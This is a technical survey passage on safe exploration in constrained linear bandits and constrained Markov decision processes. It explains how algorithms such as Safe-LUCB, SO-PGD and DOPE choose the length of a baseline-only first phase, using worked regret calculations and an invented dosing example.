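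A small tightening of the limits can remove a large piece of the safe set where two boundaries meet at a sharp angle. If both boundaries move inwards by 0.1, a right-angled corner moves by 0.14, but a 10-degree corner moves by 1.15. The best action is often at a corner. Chaudhary and Kalathil take their bound on this distance from *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (2020). The bound is proportional to the tightening, but the learner does not know the constant, which depends on the shape of the safe set.

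Other algorithms use the smallest eigenvalue in the same way. The regret proof for Safe-LUCB, the linear-bandit algorithm of Amani and colleagues, uses the eigenvalue's level at the end of the first phase as a lower bound for the second. The eigenvalue never falls below that level, because the data collected in the second phase can only add to V. Bounding it directly is hard because each second-phase action depends on earlier observations. Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm checks the eigenvalue in each round t and explores whenever it is below a constant times √t. Afsharrad and colleagues' algorithm keeps perturbing the baseline until the eigenvalue passes a threshold.

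### Optimising inside the certified set

SO-PGD computes the certified set once, at the end of the first phase, and keeps it fixed. From then on, after each round t the learner sees the gradient of that round's loss, ∇fₜ, and moves to

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η∇fₜ(xₜ)).

In the second phase, the algorithm takes a step in the direction that would have reduced the loss fastest. The step size is η = 2L/(G√T), where G bounds the length of the gradients. If the step leaves the certified set, the projection Π moves the action to the nearest point in the set. This phase needs no further safety argument, because every action it plays belongs to the certified set.

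Since the losses keep changing, Chaudhary and Kalathil measure regret against the best single safe action in hindsight. Their bound has three parts: at most 2LGn for the first phase, at most 2LG√T for the gradient steps, and a term proportional to T/√n because the best safe action may lie outside the certified set. They set n = T^(2/3), which makes the first and last parts grow at the same rate, so total regret is of order T^(2/3).

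In simulations with T = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, regret divided by T^(2/3) settled, as the theory predicts, at about 20 for linear losses and about 4 for quadratic ones. Chaudhary and Kalathil also used real electricity prices to simulate a scheduler that divided computing jobs among five servers in different parts of New York State. The scheduler ran for 10,000 rounds without breaking a limit.

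SO-PGD fixes the certified set, so it ignores the cost measurements from its second phase, which would be 99% of the data in this example. Those measurements may be less useful than one would expect from their number, because gradient descent can spend most of its time near one point. Safe-LUCB does use its second-phase data, but it observes only a noisy loss and never the costs. It can still learn about safety from the loss because the same unknown weights determine both loss and cost.

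### Choosing measurements instead of drawing them at random

Random perturbation needs no knowledge beyond d, M and the baseline, and it explores all directions equally. In the two-dimensional example, half of the squared perturbation is wasted along the baseline, where the learner already has plenty of information. If the learner instead alternates between ζ = (0, 1) and ζ = (0, −1), each play adds 0.04 of squared perturbation perpendicular to the baseline, twice as much as before. Also using the repaired γ of 0.286 raises this to 0.08, four times the original rate. The safety guarantee is unchanged because it depends only on the length of ζ.

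Usmanova and colleagues take fixed steps of equal size, forwards and backwards along each coordinate axis. A full cycle of 2p measurements gives every direction exactly the information that random vectors of the same length would give on average. Because no direction can receive too little information by chance, the learner doesn't need the minimum number of plays that the random-matrix inequality requires. They also move the centre of the measurements with the current best estimate of the solution. Their method as first stated lets measurements fall slightly outside the safe set. If that is unacceptable, they tighten each limit by the step length times the bound on the weights.

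The most informative safe action can be far from the baseline. In the example, (0, 0.5) is safe for all weights of length up to 2, and each play adds 0.25 across the baseline, more than twelve times the original rate. Safe-LUCB explores this part of the action space because it starts from the zero action, whose margin is the full τ. Random actions at distance τ/M from zero add (τ/M)²/p in every direction, compared with (d/M)²/p across the baseline for SO-PGD. Starting from zero is therefore more informative whenever the baseline has a positive cost, but it may earn much less reward.

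Khezeli and Bitar try to reduce the reward lost during exploration. Their algorithm first perturbs the baseline. Once it can certify that another action earns at least the baseline's guaranteed reward, it perturbs the action with the highest certified reward instead. In their simulation, the certified set expanded gradually between round 250 and round 50,000, and the expected reward stayed above the floor in all 250 runs.

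The same question arises when the learner chooses how often to play each of a few actions. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, consider a website whose current policy plays three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A data-collecting policy must earn at least 80% of the current policy's expected reward, whatever the rewards are, so it must play each action at least 80% as often as the current policy does. The usual practice is to mix the current policy with uniform random choice. The largest permitted amount of mixing raises the probability of the least-played action from 0.1 to 0.205.

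Zhu and Kveton do better with a method they call water-filling. They first scale the probabilities down to 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, the lowest values allowed. They then use the remaining 0.2 to raise the smallest probability until it equals the next smallest, and raise those two together to 0.26. The rarest action gets 27% more data under the same safety guarantee. Zhu and Kveton prove that no policy with this guarantee can give its least-played action a higher probability.

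Even this treats all actions as equally worth measuring, which they often are not. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, give the example of a current policy that plays three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and a proposed one with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both play the third action equally often, so data on its reward don't help show which policy is better. If the floor is again 80%, it would be safe to play the current policy 80% of the time and the proposed one otherwise. The safe policy that minimises Wan and colleagues' upper bound on the variance of the comparison plays the actions with probabilities 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40, and its bound is about 27% lower than the mixture's.

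A learner with an unknown limit needs accurate cost measurements only where they could change its final choice of action. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in an algorithm called BESIDE, which plans its measurements in rounds and stops refining the cost estimate of any action that is already clearly safe, clearly unsafe or clearly worse than a safe alternative. Suppose one action has a nearly optimal reward but is far over the limit, and another is barely over the limit but has a poor reward. BESIDE rules out the first on safety and the second on reward, because each can be ruled out with the fewest measurements that way.

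However, BESIDE can measure unsafe actions. Its guarantee covers only the action it returns, which may exceed the safety limit by a small tolerance. BESIDE therefore suits laboratory testing but not a live system. A safe first phase could use the same criterion if it measured only actions already certified as safe. Planning the measurements also takes a lot of computation, so Camilleri and colleagues use a simpler heuristic for large problems.

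Some methods combine the two approaches. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (2023) first uses forced exploration to learn roughly which actions are safe, then measures in the most ambiguous direction. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies noise-free systems in which the learner chooses the starting state. The learner repeatedly picks the lowest-cost starting state that is safe under every remaining model, observes what happens, and discards the models that the result contradicts. Because there is no noise, one measurement fully determines the system's behaviour in that direction and never needs repeating.

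### When experiments use up the margin

The 1/√n rate assumes that the learner can repeat its safe experiments any number of times. This holds in SO-PGD because the limit applies to each round separately, so a disturbance in one round doesn't reduce the margin in later rounds. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) examines systems where experiments use up the margin.

In the main example, a device has a fixed amount of thermal headroom h, which never recovers. A command of size u earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of the headroom. The device may be healthy, with θ = 0, or worn, with a known positive θ. The controller sees only a noisy signal with mean θu. If the device is healthy, the controller should always give the largest command, but to do so safely, it must first rule out that the device is worn.

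Each command provides θ²u²/(2σ²) units of evidence, where σ is again the scale of the noise. If the device is worn, the same command uses θu² of the headroom. The controller therefore gets θ/(2σ²) units of evidence for each unit of headroom it risks. Before it exceeds what a worn device could stand, it can collect at most

θh/(2σ²)

in total, however long the run and however cleverly it chooses its commands. Small commands are safer but proportionately less informative. With θ = 1, h = 10 and σ = 1, the ceiling is 5 units. If the permitted probability of a violation over the whole run is 1/T², the controller needs about 2 log T units to be reliably able to treat a healthy device as healthy. That is about 14 for T = 1,000 and 28 for T = 1,000,000.

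A safe controller must therefore keep treating the device as possibly worn in a fixed fraction of runs, even when the device is healthy. With commands of at most 1 and T = 1,000, a controller that never exceeds the worn device's budget earns at most 100, while one designed for a device known to be healthy earns 1,000. Saligrama proves that every safe controller's regret in this example grows in proportion to T.

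He also gives conditions under which learning succeeds. The controller needs a safe experiment that it can repeat indefinitely, that keeps providing information, and that returns the system to the same state each time. In his braking example, braking as hard as possible is both the safest action and an informative one, and a controller that uses it to learn has regret of order √(T log T).

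## Deciding how long the first phase should last

If the learner can repeat its safe experiments indefinitely, it has to decide when to stop. Each extra round of the first phase earns little reward but lets the learner operate closer to the safety limit in all later rounds. The length of the first phase affects regret but not safety, because the learner afterwards plays only actions it has certified as safe. Amani and colleagues worked out this trade-off for linear bandits in Safe-LUCB, and it also appears in a much simpler problem with a single unknown number.

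### A dose with one unknown slope

In an invented example, a clinic gives a dose x to one new patient each round. The reward is the benefit, which equals the dose. The average toxicity is θx and must not exceed 1. The true slope θ is 1, so the best safe dose is 1, but at the start the clinic knows only that θ is at most 2. Its baseline is therefore x = 0.5, the highest dose that is safe for every slope up to 2. Each toxicity measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

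In the first phase, the clinic gives the baseline dose n times. Repeating the baseline is informative here because its toxicity depends on the only unknown. Each measurement divided by 0.5 is an estimate of the slope with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n of them has a standard error of 1/√n. The clinic adds two standard errors to this average as a precaution, and for the rest of the run it gives the highest dose that would be safe at the resulting slope. If the average happens to equal the true slope, that dose is

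1/(1 + 2/√n).

Each first-phase round loses 0.5 compared with the best safe dose, and each later round loses 2/(√n + 2). Total regret is therefore

0.5n + (T − n) × 2/(√n + 2).

For a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds, this gives:

| Length of first phase (n) | Certified dose | Regret in first phase | Regret in second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.833 | 50 | 166,700 | 167,000 |
| 8,000 | 0.978 | 4,000 | 21,700 | 25,700 |
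| 15,900 | 0.984 | 7,950 | 15,400 | 23,300 |
| 32,000 | 0.989 | 16,000 | 10,700 | 26,700 |
| 100,000 | 0.994 | 50,000 | 5,700 | 55,700 |

When T is much larger than n, and n is large, the total is close to 0.5n + 2T/√n. Setting the derivative to zero gives n^(3/2) = 2T, so the best length is about

n = (2T)^(2/3),

or 15,900 rounds. Regret at that length is about 1.5 × (2T)^(2/3), one third of it from the first phase. A run eight times as long needs a first phase four times as long, and has four times the regret.

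The clinic only needs to get the length roughly right. Halving or doubling the best length adds only 10–15% to the regret, whereas ending the first phase after 100 rounds multiplies the regret by seven. The clinic also needs a rough idea of T. If it plans for a million rounds and the programme ends after 100,000, its regret is about 9,300, compared with 4,900 if the first phase had been the best length for 100,000 rounds.

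The answer changes if the benefit peaks at x = 0.8 and falls after that. The best dose then has a toxicity of 0.8, so the safety gap Δ is 0.2, and the clinic only has to certify a dose of 0.8. This requires the estimate plus two standard errors to be at most 1.25. With a perfectly accurate estimate, 64 rounds would be enough. To allow for an estimate that is two standard errors too high, the clinic needs 1 + 4/√n ≤ 1.25, which takes 256 rounds. The clinic loses 0.3 in each of these rounds, about 77 in total, and nothing afterwards, however long the run.

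### How Safe-LUCB works

Safe-LUCB handles p-dimensional actions and must also learn which action is best. Each action x has a loss μ·x between −1 and 1, which the learner tries to minimise. The weights μ are unknown and have length at most M. An action is safe if μ·Bx ≤ τ, where B is a known matrix. The learner observes only the noisy losses.

1. For the first n rounds, play random actions from the starting set ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/M.
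2. In each later round, use all the losses so far to recompute the confidence ellipsoid and the certified safe set, with the same formulas as in SO-PGD except that the cost of an action is now μ·Bx.
3. Among the certified actions x and the plausible weights v, find the pair with the lowest loss v·x.
4. Play that action, record its loss and return to step 2.

When B is invertible, a simple way to draw the random actions is to pick a point z on the unit sphere and play εB⁻¹z, where ε is at most τ/M and small enough that all these actions are available. Each draw then adds at least

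λ₀ = ε²/(p‖B‖²)

to the information in every direction, on average, where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a vector.

Step 3 is hard to compute exactly because the optimisation problem is not convex. In their simulations, Amani and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid with a larger shape that has 2p corners. The learner then solves one convex problem per corner in each round, but the radius of the confidence set grows by a factor of √p.

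### The regret of safety

Suppose that in some second-phase round the learner picks the action x together with the favourable weights v. If x* is the best safe action, the regret in that round is

μ·x − μ·x* = (μ·x − v·x) + (v·x − μ·x*).

The first bracket is the estimation error, which is how much worse the action is than the learner's optimistic prediction. Ordinary bandit algorithms have it too. It shrinks as the learner measures the actions it plays, and its total over the run is of order p√T, up to logarithmic factors.

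Amani and colleagues call the second bracket the *regret of safety*. Without a safety limit it could never be positive, because the learner could always pick x* with the true weights, and so would only pick another pair if its predicted loss were at least as low. With a limit, x* may lie outside the certified set, and the learner then has to choose something else.

To bound this loss, they shrink x* towards zero until it fits. The action αx* costs at most ατ under the true weights. The least favourable weights in the ellipsoid can raise this by at most 2αβw, where w is the uncertainty about the cost of x*, calculated from V. The learner can therefore certify αx* for

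α = τ/(τ + 2βw).

Losses are at most 1 in size, so playing αx* instead of x* adds at most 1 − α to the loss, which is less than 2βw/τ. The clinic's certified dose, 1/(1 + 2/√n), is the best dose shrunk in the same way.

The first phase makes w small, by the same eigenvalue argument as in SO-PGD. If n is at least (8L²/λ₀) log(p/δ), then with high probability the regret of safety in each second-phase round is at most

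2√2 ‖B‖Lβ / (τ√(λ₀n + 2r)),

which shrinks as 1/√n.

### Two formulas for the length

If the first phase lasts n of the T rounds, the bound on total regret is the sum of 2n for that phase, the estimation error, and the regret of safety for each of the remaining T − n rounds. The best n depends on the safety gap.

If Δ is positive, the learner can certify x* itself once 2βw ≤ Δ. The regret of safety then disappears, and the rest of the run is like an ordinary bandit problem. This happens after

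n = 8‖B‖²L²β²/(λ₀Δ²) − 2r/λ₀

rounds, or after the minimum of (8L²/λ₀) log(p/δ) if that is larger. Since β² grows only as log T, so does the length, and total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the gap makes the first phase about four times as long. Amani and colleagues also describe a variant whose length doesn't depend on T at all. The learner discards any weights that have ever been outside the confidence set, so once x* is certified it stays certified.

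If Δ is zero or unknown, the learner has to balance the two phases. With n = T^a, the first phase costs about T^a and the regret of safety about T/√n = T^(1 − a/2). These are equal at a = 2/3. Minimising the bound with its constants gives

n = (‖B‖LβT / (τ√(2λ₀)))^(2/3),

again subject to the minimum, and regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, the same rate as SO-PGD's.

In Safe-LUCB's setting, the short first phase applies only when the safety limit does not change which action is best. The available actions form a convex set and the loss is linear, so moving slightly from x* towards any available action with a lower loss would reduce the loss. If x* had a positive safety gap Δ, a small enough move would also be safe, so x* would not be the best safe action. Δ can therefore be positive only if x* is the best of all available actions, safe or unsafe, and it is zero when the limit rules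 out a better one.

Positive gaps are more common when the learner chooses from a short list of actions, because the best safe action will rarely meet the limit exactly. They are also guaranteed when the limit is a floor on reward, set at a fraction 1 − α of a positive baseline reward. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it exceeds the floor by at least α times the baseline reward, which gives the learner a lower bound on Δ from the start. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), which studies such floors, needs only the smallest eigenvalue of V to grow as log t. It also points out that the certified set has to expand only in the direction of the best action.

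If the gap is known but very small, certifying the optimum is not worthwhile. If the clinic's benefit peaked at x = 0.99, certifying that dose would take about 157,000 rounds and lose 76,800. Stopping after 15,900 rounds and using a slightly lower dose afterwards would lose 13,300 in total. For a run of a million rounds, the two phase lengths are equal at a gap of about 0.03. This gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3).

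Overestimating the gap can also cause a large loss. If the clinic stopped after 256 rounds because it expected the benefit to peak at x = 0.8, but the benefit kept rising up to x = 1, it would lose about 111,000, though its patients would be no less safe.

The formulas are also conservative. With the clinic's numbers and L = 1, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula for an unknown gap gives 23,800 rounds instead of 15,900. For a gap of 0.2, the other formula gives 5,400 instead of 256, or 21 times as many. Most of this increase comes from β, which is 2.6 times as wide as two standard errors because it has to hold in every round at once. The formula squares β, so the extra width multiplies the number of rounds by nearly 7. The rest comes from an allowance for unlucky random draws and from treating the best action as the longest one available.

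### When the learner does not know the gap

When Δ is unknown, the learner could use the longer first phase meant for Δ = 0, but it might then keep experimenting long after it could have certified x*. GSLUCB, a variant of Safe-LUCB, estimates the gap during the first phase and ends the phase early if it can. It starts with the planned length for Δ = 0. After each round, it computes a lower bound on the gap, Δₜ. If Δₜ is positive, GSLUCB puts it into the formula for a known gap to get a new planned length. The first phase ends when it reaches the current planned length or the length for Δ = 0, whichever is shorter.

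The clinic could use the same rule if the benefit peaked at 0.8. Suppose its estimates equal the true slope throughout. After t rounds, the highest plausible slope is 1 + 2/√t, and the lower bound on the gap is

1 − 0.8 × (1 + 2/√t) = 0.2 − 1.6/√t.

The bound is not positive until after round 64, so the plan stays at 15,900 rounds until then. At round 256 the bound is 0.1. A gap of that size would need 1,024 rounds, so the clinic continues. At round 576 the bound is 0.133. A gap of that size needs exactly 576 rounds, so the first phase ends. Because the clinic didn't know the gap, it ran 320 extra rounds and lost an extra 96 units of reward. Under the original plan, it would have lost nearly 4,800 units over the whole first phase.

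This clinic could manage without GSLUCB because it knows the benefit of every dose and could stop once it had certified 0.8. In Safe-LUCB, the learner doesn't know which action is best. To find Δₜ, it has to work out which action would be best under each plausible weight vector and take the smallest resulting gap. This is hard to compute in general, so Amani and colleagues give a practical method only for a finite list of actions. For each action, the learner considers the plausible weights that make that action safe and at least as good as every action known to be safe. It finds the action's smallest gap under those weights, then takes the minimum over all the actions.

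They tested the method on 20 random problems, each with 15 actions in four dimensions and a positive gap. GSLUCB had much lower average regret than Safe-LUCB with Δ set to zero, and came close to Safe-LUCB with the true gap. They did not analyse GSLUCB's regret separately, but they say its worst case would match the T^(2/3) bound. The eigenvalue guarantee holds for a first phase whose length is fixed in advance, whereas GSLUCB chooses the length from the data. The learner could avoid this problem by computing the smallest eigenvalue of V directly from the actions it has played. In 2026 Zuo and Stradi proved a regret bound for a first phase that ends by a stopping rule, though their first phase searches for a safer baseline.

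### What the dose example leaves out

With two standard errors and normally distributed noise, there is a 2.3% chance that the clinic's certified dose is above 1. If it is, the clinic would give too much to about 984,000 patients, because it never revises the dose. Safe-LUCB's wider β limits the chance of any such error during the whole run to δ.

Freezing the certificate also wastes data. Higher doses affect toxicity more, so they provide more information about the slope. If the clinic kept updating its estimate and always gave the highest certified dose, its regret over a million rounds would be about 2,000, or about 5,000 with a certificate wide enough for a million checks. A separate first phase is therefore unnecessary in one dimension. With more dimensions, the learner may settle on actions that provide no information about a direction that matters, and a first phase prevents this.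 In a two-dimensional simulation by Amani and colleagues with T = 100,000, the formula for a known gap gave a first phase of 1,054 rounds, and omitting that phase led to much higher regret.

Amani and colleagues left open whether T^(2/3) regret could be improved when Δ is zero. For a related problem, Pacchiano and colleagues proved a lower bound that leaves room for improvement. Up to constants, it is the larger of p√T and (1 − r₀)/d², where r₀ is the baseline's reward. Later algorithms reach √T regret without a first phase, including those in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) and *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025).

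The example also puts the limit on *average* toxicity. At the certified dose, nearly half the patients would have a measured toxicity above 1, and even at the baseline about 16% would. Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the realised cost instead, and they also derive a starting interval of safe doses from known bounds.

### Later algorithms with the same two phases

*The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) extends the design to actions that produce several responses at once, such as the flows in a power grid. The responses must stay inside a known region of any shape, but the learner doesn't know how they depend on the action. As in Safe-LUCB, the learner first plays random actions from a starting set and then acts optimistically inside the certified set.

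Their analysis replaces the shrinking of x* with a property of the region that they call *sharpness*. If the boundary moves inwards by a distance s, the sharpness is the greatest distance from any point of the original region to the nearest point that remains. For every convex region with an interior, the sharpness is at most proportional to s, so a first phase of T^(2/3) rounds again gives regret of order T^(2/3). The first phase must also be long enough that the shrunken region is not empty. Its minimum length is proportional to 1/h², where h is the furthest the boundary can move inwards before nothing is left. The learner needs to know h or a lower bound on it. In simulations with three regions that had the same h, the learner lost more reward in those with sharper corners.

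The best length is different for some non-convex regions. For example, the region under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1 narrows to a point at the origin. Moving its boundary inwards by s removes everything within about √(2s) of that point. Since s shrinks as 1/√n, the regret of safety shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and balancing the two phases gives a first-phase length and a regret bound that are both of order T^(4/5).

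*The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) adds a privacy requirement. A coordinator chooses an action for each of several users, for instance an electricity price, and their combined responses must respect a shared limit. Each user adds random noise to its response before reporting it, to keep the response private. The noise widens the confidence sets, so the coordinator needs a longer first phase. Its length is (2/λ₀)(βT)^(2/3), where β is now the largest radius for any user, and regret is of order T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3). If privacy makes the total noise eight times as large, the first phase becomes about four times as long.

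Noise does more damage for some users than for others. When responses are noiseless and the safe region is a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), Zibaie and colleagues recommend adding noise in proportion to the range of responses the shared limit allows each user. Users close to a tight limit therefore get less privacy. In a 30,000-round simulation, the researchers tried all six ways of assigning three noise levels to three users. The recommended assignment had the lowest average regret, and the reverse order had the highest.

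The simulation is less informative about realistic privacy levels. It set the privacy parameter δ, the probability that the guarantee fails, to 0.9, although δ should be small. A value of 0.00001 would need about six times as much noise and a first phase more than three times as long. The run was also too short for the theory to apply. With the simulation's constants and the paper's sampling scheme, the regret theorem requires a first phase of at least 320,000 rounds, more than ten times the length of the whole run.

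In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), a learner works on several related tasks, each with a minimum reward requirement. The separate first phase lasts one epoch, during which the learner explores safely using baseline actions. In later epochs, it chooses actions using what it has learned across the tasks.

The balance between the phases can also come out differently when the data are unreliable. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) has no safe baseline and allows an adversary to alter the limits by a total amount C. With a first phase of T^b rounds, regret is of order

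max(√T, T^b) + C × T^(1 − b).

The last term equals CT/n, so a longer first phase reduces the effect of the corruption. If C is a constant, b = 1/2 is best and regret is of order √T. If C grows as √T, b = 3/4 is best and regret is of order T^(3/4). The longer first phase improves the regret bound but not the bound on violations, because without a baseline the learner can break the limits while it explores.

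## Carrying out both phases in multi-step decisions

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action affects the next state, and so the costs the learner may incur later. At each of the H steps of an episode, the system is in one of S states and the learner picks one of A actions. The learner receives a reward and a cost, each between 0 and 1, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the step, state and action. These probabilities are unknown at the start. As before, τ is the limit on an episode's expected total cost.

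In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) tested their algorithm on a problem small enough to follow by hand. Three states form a circle, and in each state the learner can either move on to the next or stay. Moving has no reward or cost. Staying has a cost of 1 and a reward proportional to the number of the state, so state 3 is the best place to stay. (The paper lists this reward as a cost to be minimised, but then moving at every step would be optimal.) An episode has six steps, and the limit on total cost is 3. Starting from state 1, the best policy moves twice, stays three times in state 3 and moves once more.

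Safety in this problem is a property of the whole policy, so the certified safe set is now a set of policies. The action "stay in state 3" is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. Three stays respect the limit and a fourth breaks it, but a policy may stay four times in half of its episodes if it stays only twice in the others.

The usual way to solve a multi-step problem is to work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state. This fails here, because the right action at one step depends on how much cost the policy incurs at all the others. Instead, the learner describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the list of probabilities w that it is in state s and takes action a at step h. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities:

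reward = Σ w(h, s, a) r(h, s, a), cost = Σ w(h, s, a) c(h, s, a) ≤ τ.

The probabilities must also be consistent with the transitions, so that the chance of acting in a state equals the chance of arriving there. All these conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the best w. In each state, the policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its w. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives a third policy whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two, and the algorithms below rely heavily on this.

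### A first phase of pure baseline play

OptPess-LP and DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) both start by playing the baseline without perturbing it, unlike SO-PGD. They count how often each action occurs in each state at each step, and record which state follows.

This phase is needed because pessimism at first rules out every policy, including the baseline. A policy's pessimistic cost is its estimated cost plus a penalty for every state and action it may visit, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer data. The baseline is known to be safe, but the learner has not yet collected enough data to confirm this.

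OptPess-LP runs a test before every episode. Liu and colleagues have it play the baseline for as long as the baseline's pessimistic cost is at or above the midpoint between its true cost and the limit,

(c₀ + τ)/2.

If the baseline has a cost of 0.6 in the three-state problem, the midpoint is 1.8. Below that, the baseline passes with half its margin to spare, so policies close to it pass too. The number of baseline episodes is at most of order H⁴S³A/min(d, d²), up to logarithmic factors.

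DOPE instead fixes the length of the first phase in advance, at K_o episodes, where K_o is of order

S²AH⁴/d².

The formula comes from adding up penalties. If the baseline still fails the pessimistic test after k episodes, its penalty must have exceeded d in each one, so the penalties total more than kd. But each penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the total is at most of order SH²√(Ak). These two bounds are compatible only while k is at most of order S²AH⁴/d².

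This argument assumes that the baseline's penalty never rises, but *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can. DOPE's confidence widths depend on how variable the next state appears to be. If a next state first appears on the 101st visit, the estimated variability rises and the width can grow. Yu, Lee and colleagues repair the argument by using widths that depend only on the number of visits. The gap in the original argument affects how long the first phase lasts, but not safety.

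When the first phase ends, the learner can certify the baseline and policies near it as safe, but it has no data on anything the baseline never does. Suppose the baseline moves twice, stays in state 3 at the third step with probability 0.6, and moves at every later step. The best policy also stays at the fourth step. DOPE keeps separate estimates for each step, so data on staying at the third step don't improve its estimates for staying at the fourth.

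The learner can still try the missing action occasionally. For a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.01, DOPE's penalty for an untried action in this problem is about 1,900, although an episode's total cost can't exceed 6. If the baseline passes the test by a margin of 1.2, the learner can take the missing action in about one episode in 1,600. The penalty falls as the learner takes the action more, which lets it take the action more often. Exploration away from the baseline therefore happens almost entirely in the second phase.

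### The second phase as a linear program

In every later episode, DOPE solves a linear program like the one above, with three changes. It replaces the unknown cost of each state and action by a pessimistic one,

estimated cost + β + Hb,

where β is the confidence width for the cost and b is the sum of the widths for the next-state probabilities. The factor H is there because shifting a probability of x between next states changes the expected later cost by at most Hx. The reward becomes optimistic,

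estimated reward + (H/d)(3β + Hb).

Finally, the program optimises over both the policy and the transition probabilities in the confidence set. It therefore needs a variable for every combination of step, state, action and next state. With 21 states, two actions and ten steps, there are 8,820 variables. OptPess-LP uses its estimated transition probabilities instead and needs only 420.

Choosing a favourable model might seem dangerous, since the true one may lead to more cost. The penalty Hb covers the difference. As long as the confidence set contains the true model,

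true cost ≤ cost under the chosen model + expected total of Hb ≤ pessimistic cost ≤ τ.

With probability at least 1 − 5δ, this holds in every episode of the run. One step of the proof uses a bound of b on the difference between the true and chosen probabilities, but the difference can be as large as 2b because they can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. The conclusion still holds because the sum of the differences counts every shifted probability twice, once where it is removed and once where it is added.

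The argument applies to any solution of the program, whenever one exists. A learner could therefore ignore the formula for K_o, try to solve the program before each episode, and play the baseline if there is no solution.

### Why the bonus depends on the margin

Pessimism can exclude the best safe policy. Suppose its true cost is exactly τ and its pessimistic cost is τ + u. Ignoring the baseline's own penalty, which is small by now, the learner can certify a mixture that plays the best policy with probability

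α = d/(d + u)

and the baseline otherwise. Compared with the best policy, the mixture loses at most (1 − α)H of reward, which equals Hu/(d + u). A bonus of H/d for each unit of penalty adds α(H/d)u, which is also Hu/(d + u). With H = 6, d = 2.4 and u = 0.6, for example, α is 0.8, and both the largest possible loss and the bonus are 1.2.

The mixture's optimistic reward, which includes its bonus, is therefore at least the true reward of the best safe policy. The learner plays the certified policy with the highest optimistic reward, so its regret in an episode is at most the gap between that policy's optimistic and true rewards. This gap comes from bonuses and model errors, which both shrink in the places the policy visits. Summing them over the run gives regret of order √T. A smaller margin requires a larger bonus, so the bound includes a factor of 1/d.

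Yu and colleagues reduce the dependence on the episode length H with DOPE+. DOPE's penalty allows the later cost to vary by as much as H at every step. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and this variance is divided among the steps. They bound the sum of the step variances by 2H², instead of the H³ from the cruder argument. This changes the factor in the main part of the penalty from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller when episodes are longer than 16 steps.

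Up to constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

| Algorithm | Episodes of baseline play | Leading term of regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A/min(d, d²) | (H³/d)√(S³AT) |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A/d² | (H³/d)S√(AT) |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A/d² | (H^2.5/d)S√(AT) |

With high probability, none of the three violates the limit. If the baseline margin is a fixed fraction of H, the leading term for DOPE+ becomes H^1.5 S√(AT), which is only a factor of √S above the best any algorithm can achieve even without a safety limit.

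### What the experiments found

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and other algorithms in simulation, averaging results over 20 runs per problem. Besides the three-state circle, they used a media-streaming problem with a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the learner chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow service, which delivers one with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average.

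The baseline for each problem was the best policy under a limit set at 20% of the real one, though the appendix lists 10% for these two problems. Computing it requires the true model, so the baseline probably earned more reward than one an operator would have at the same cost.

Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit. DOPE's regret grew steadily during the first phase, then slowed towards √T growth. OptPess-LP kept using the baseline policy for long stretches, and in the streaming problem its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had begun to level off. OptCMDP, an algorithm with no safety penalty, had the lowest regret in the streaming problem but repeatedly broke the limit. In a third problem, ordering a shop's stock over a week, DOPE's regret began growing more slowly when the fixed first phase ended.

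Bura and colleagues attribute DOPE's advantage over OptPess-LP to its optimism about the model as well as the reward. However, the two algorithms also have different confidence widths. Every transition in the three-state problem is certain, so DOPE's widths for the next state shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of visits, while OptPess-LP's shrink only as 1/√n. For the baseline described earlier, with a million episodes and δ = 0.01, DOPE meets its condition for leaving the baseline after about 13,000 episodes, and OptPess-LP after about 380,000. The difference in widths could therefore account for much of the time OptPess-LP spent on the baseline, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

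The formula for K_o is a poor guide to these numbers. With a baseline at 20% of the limit, it gives

- three-state problem: 3² × 2 × 6⁴ / 2.4² ≈ 4,000 episodes
- media streaming: 21² × 2 × 10⁴ / 4² ≈ 550,000 episodes

before constants and logarithms. The confidence widths alone add a factor of about 90 to the first figure and 100 to the second, which raises them to about 370,000 and 55 million. For the three-state problem, this is nearly 30 times the 13,000 episodes that the baseline needs. The proof has to allow for the worst problem of a given size. In the streaming problem it allows for 21 possible next states at every step, but the buffer can gain or lose only one packet at a time, so there are at most three.

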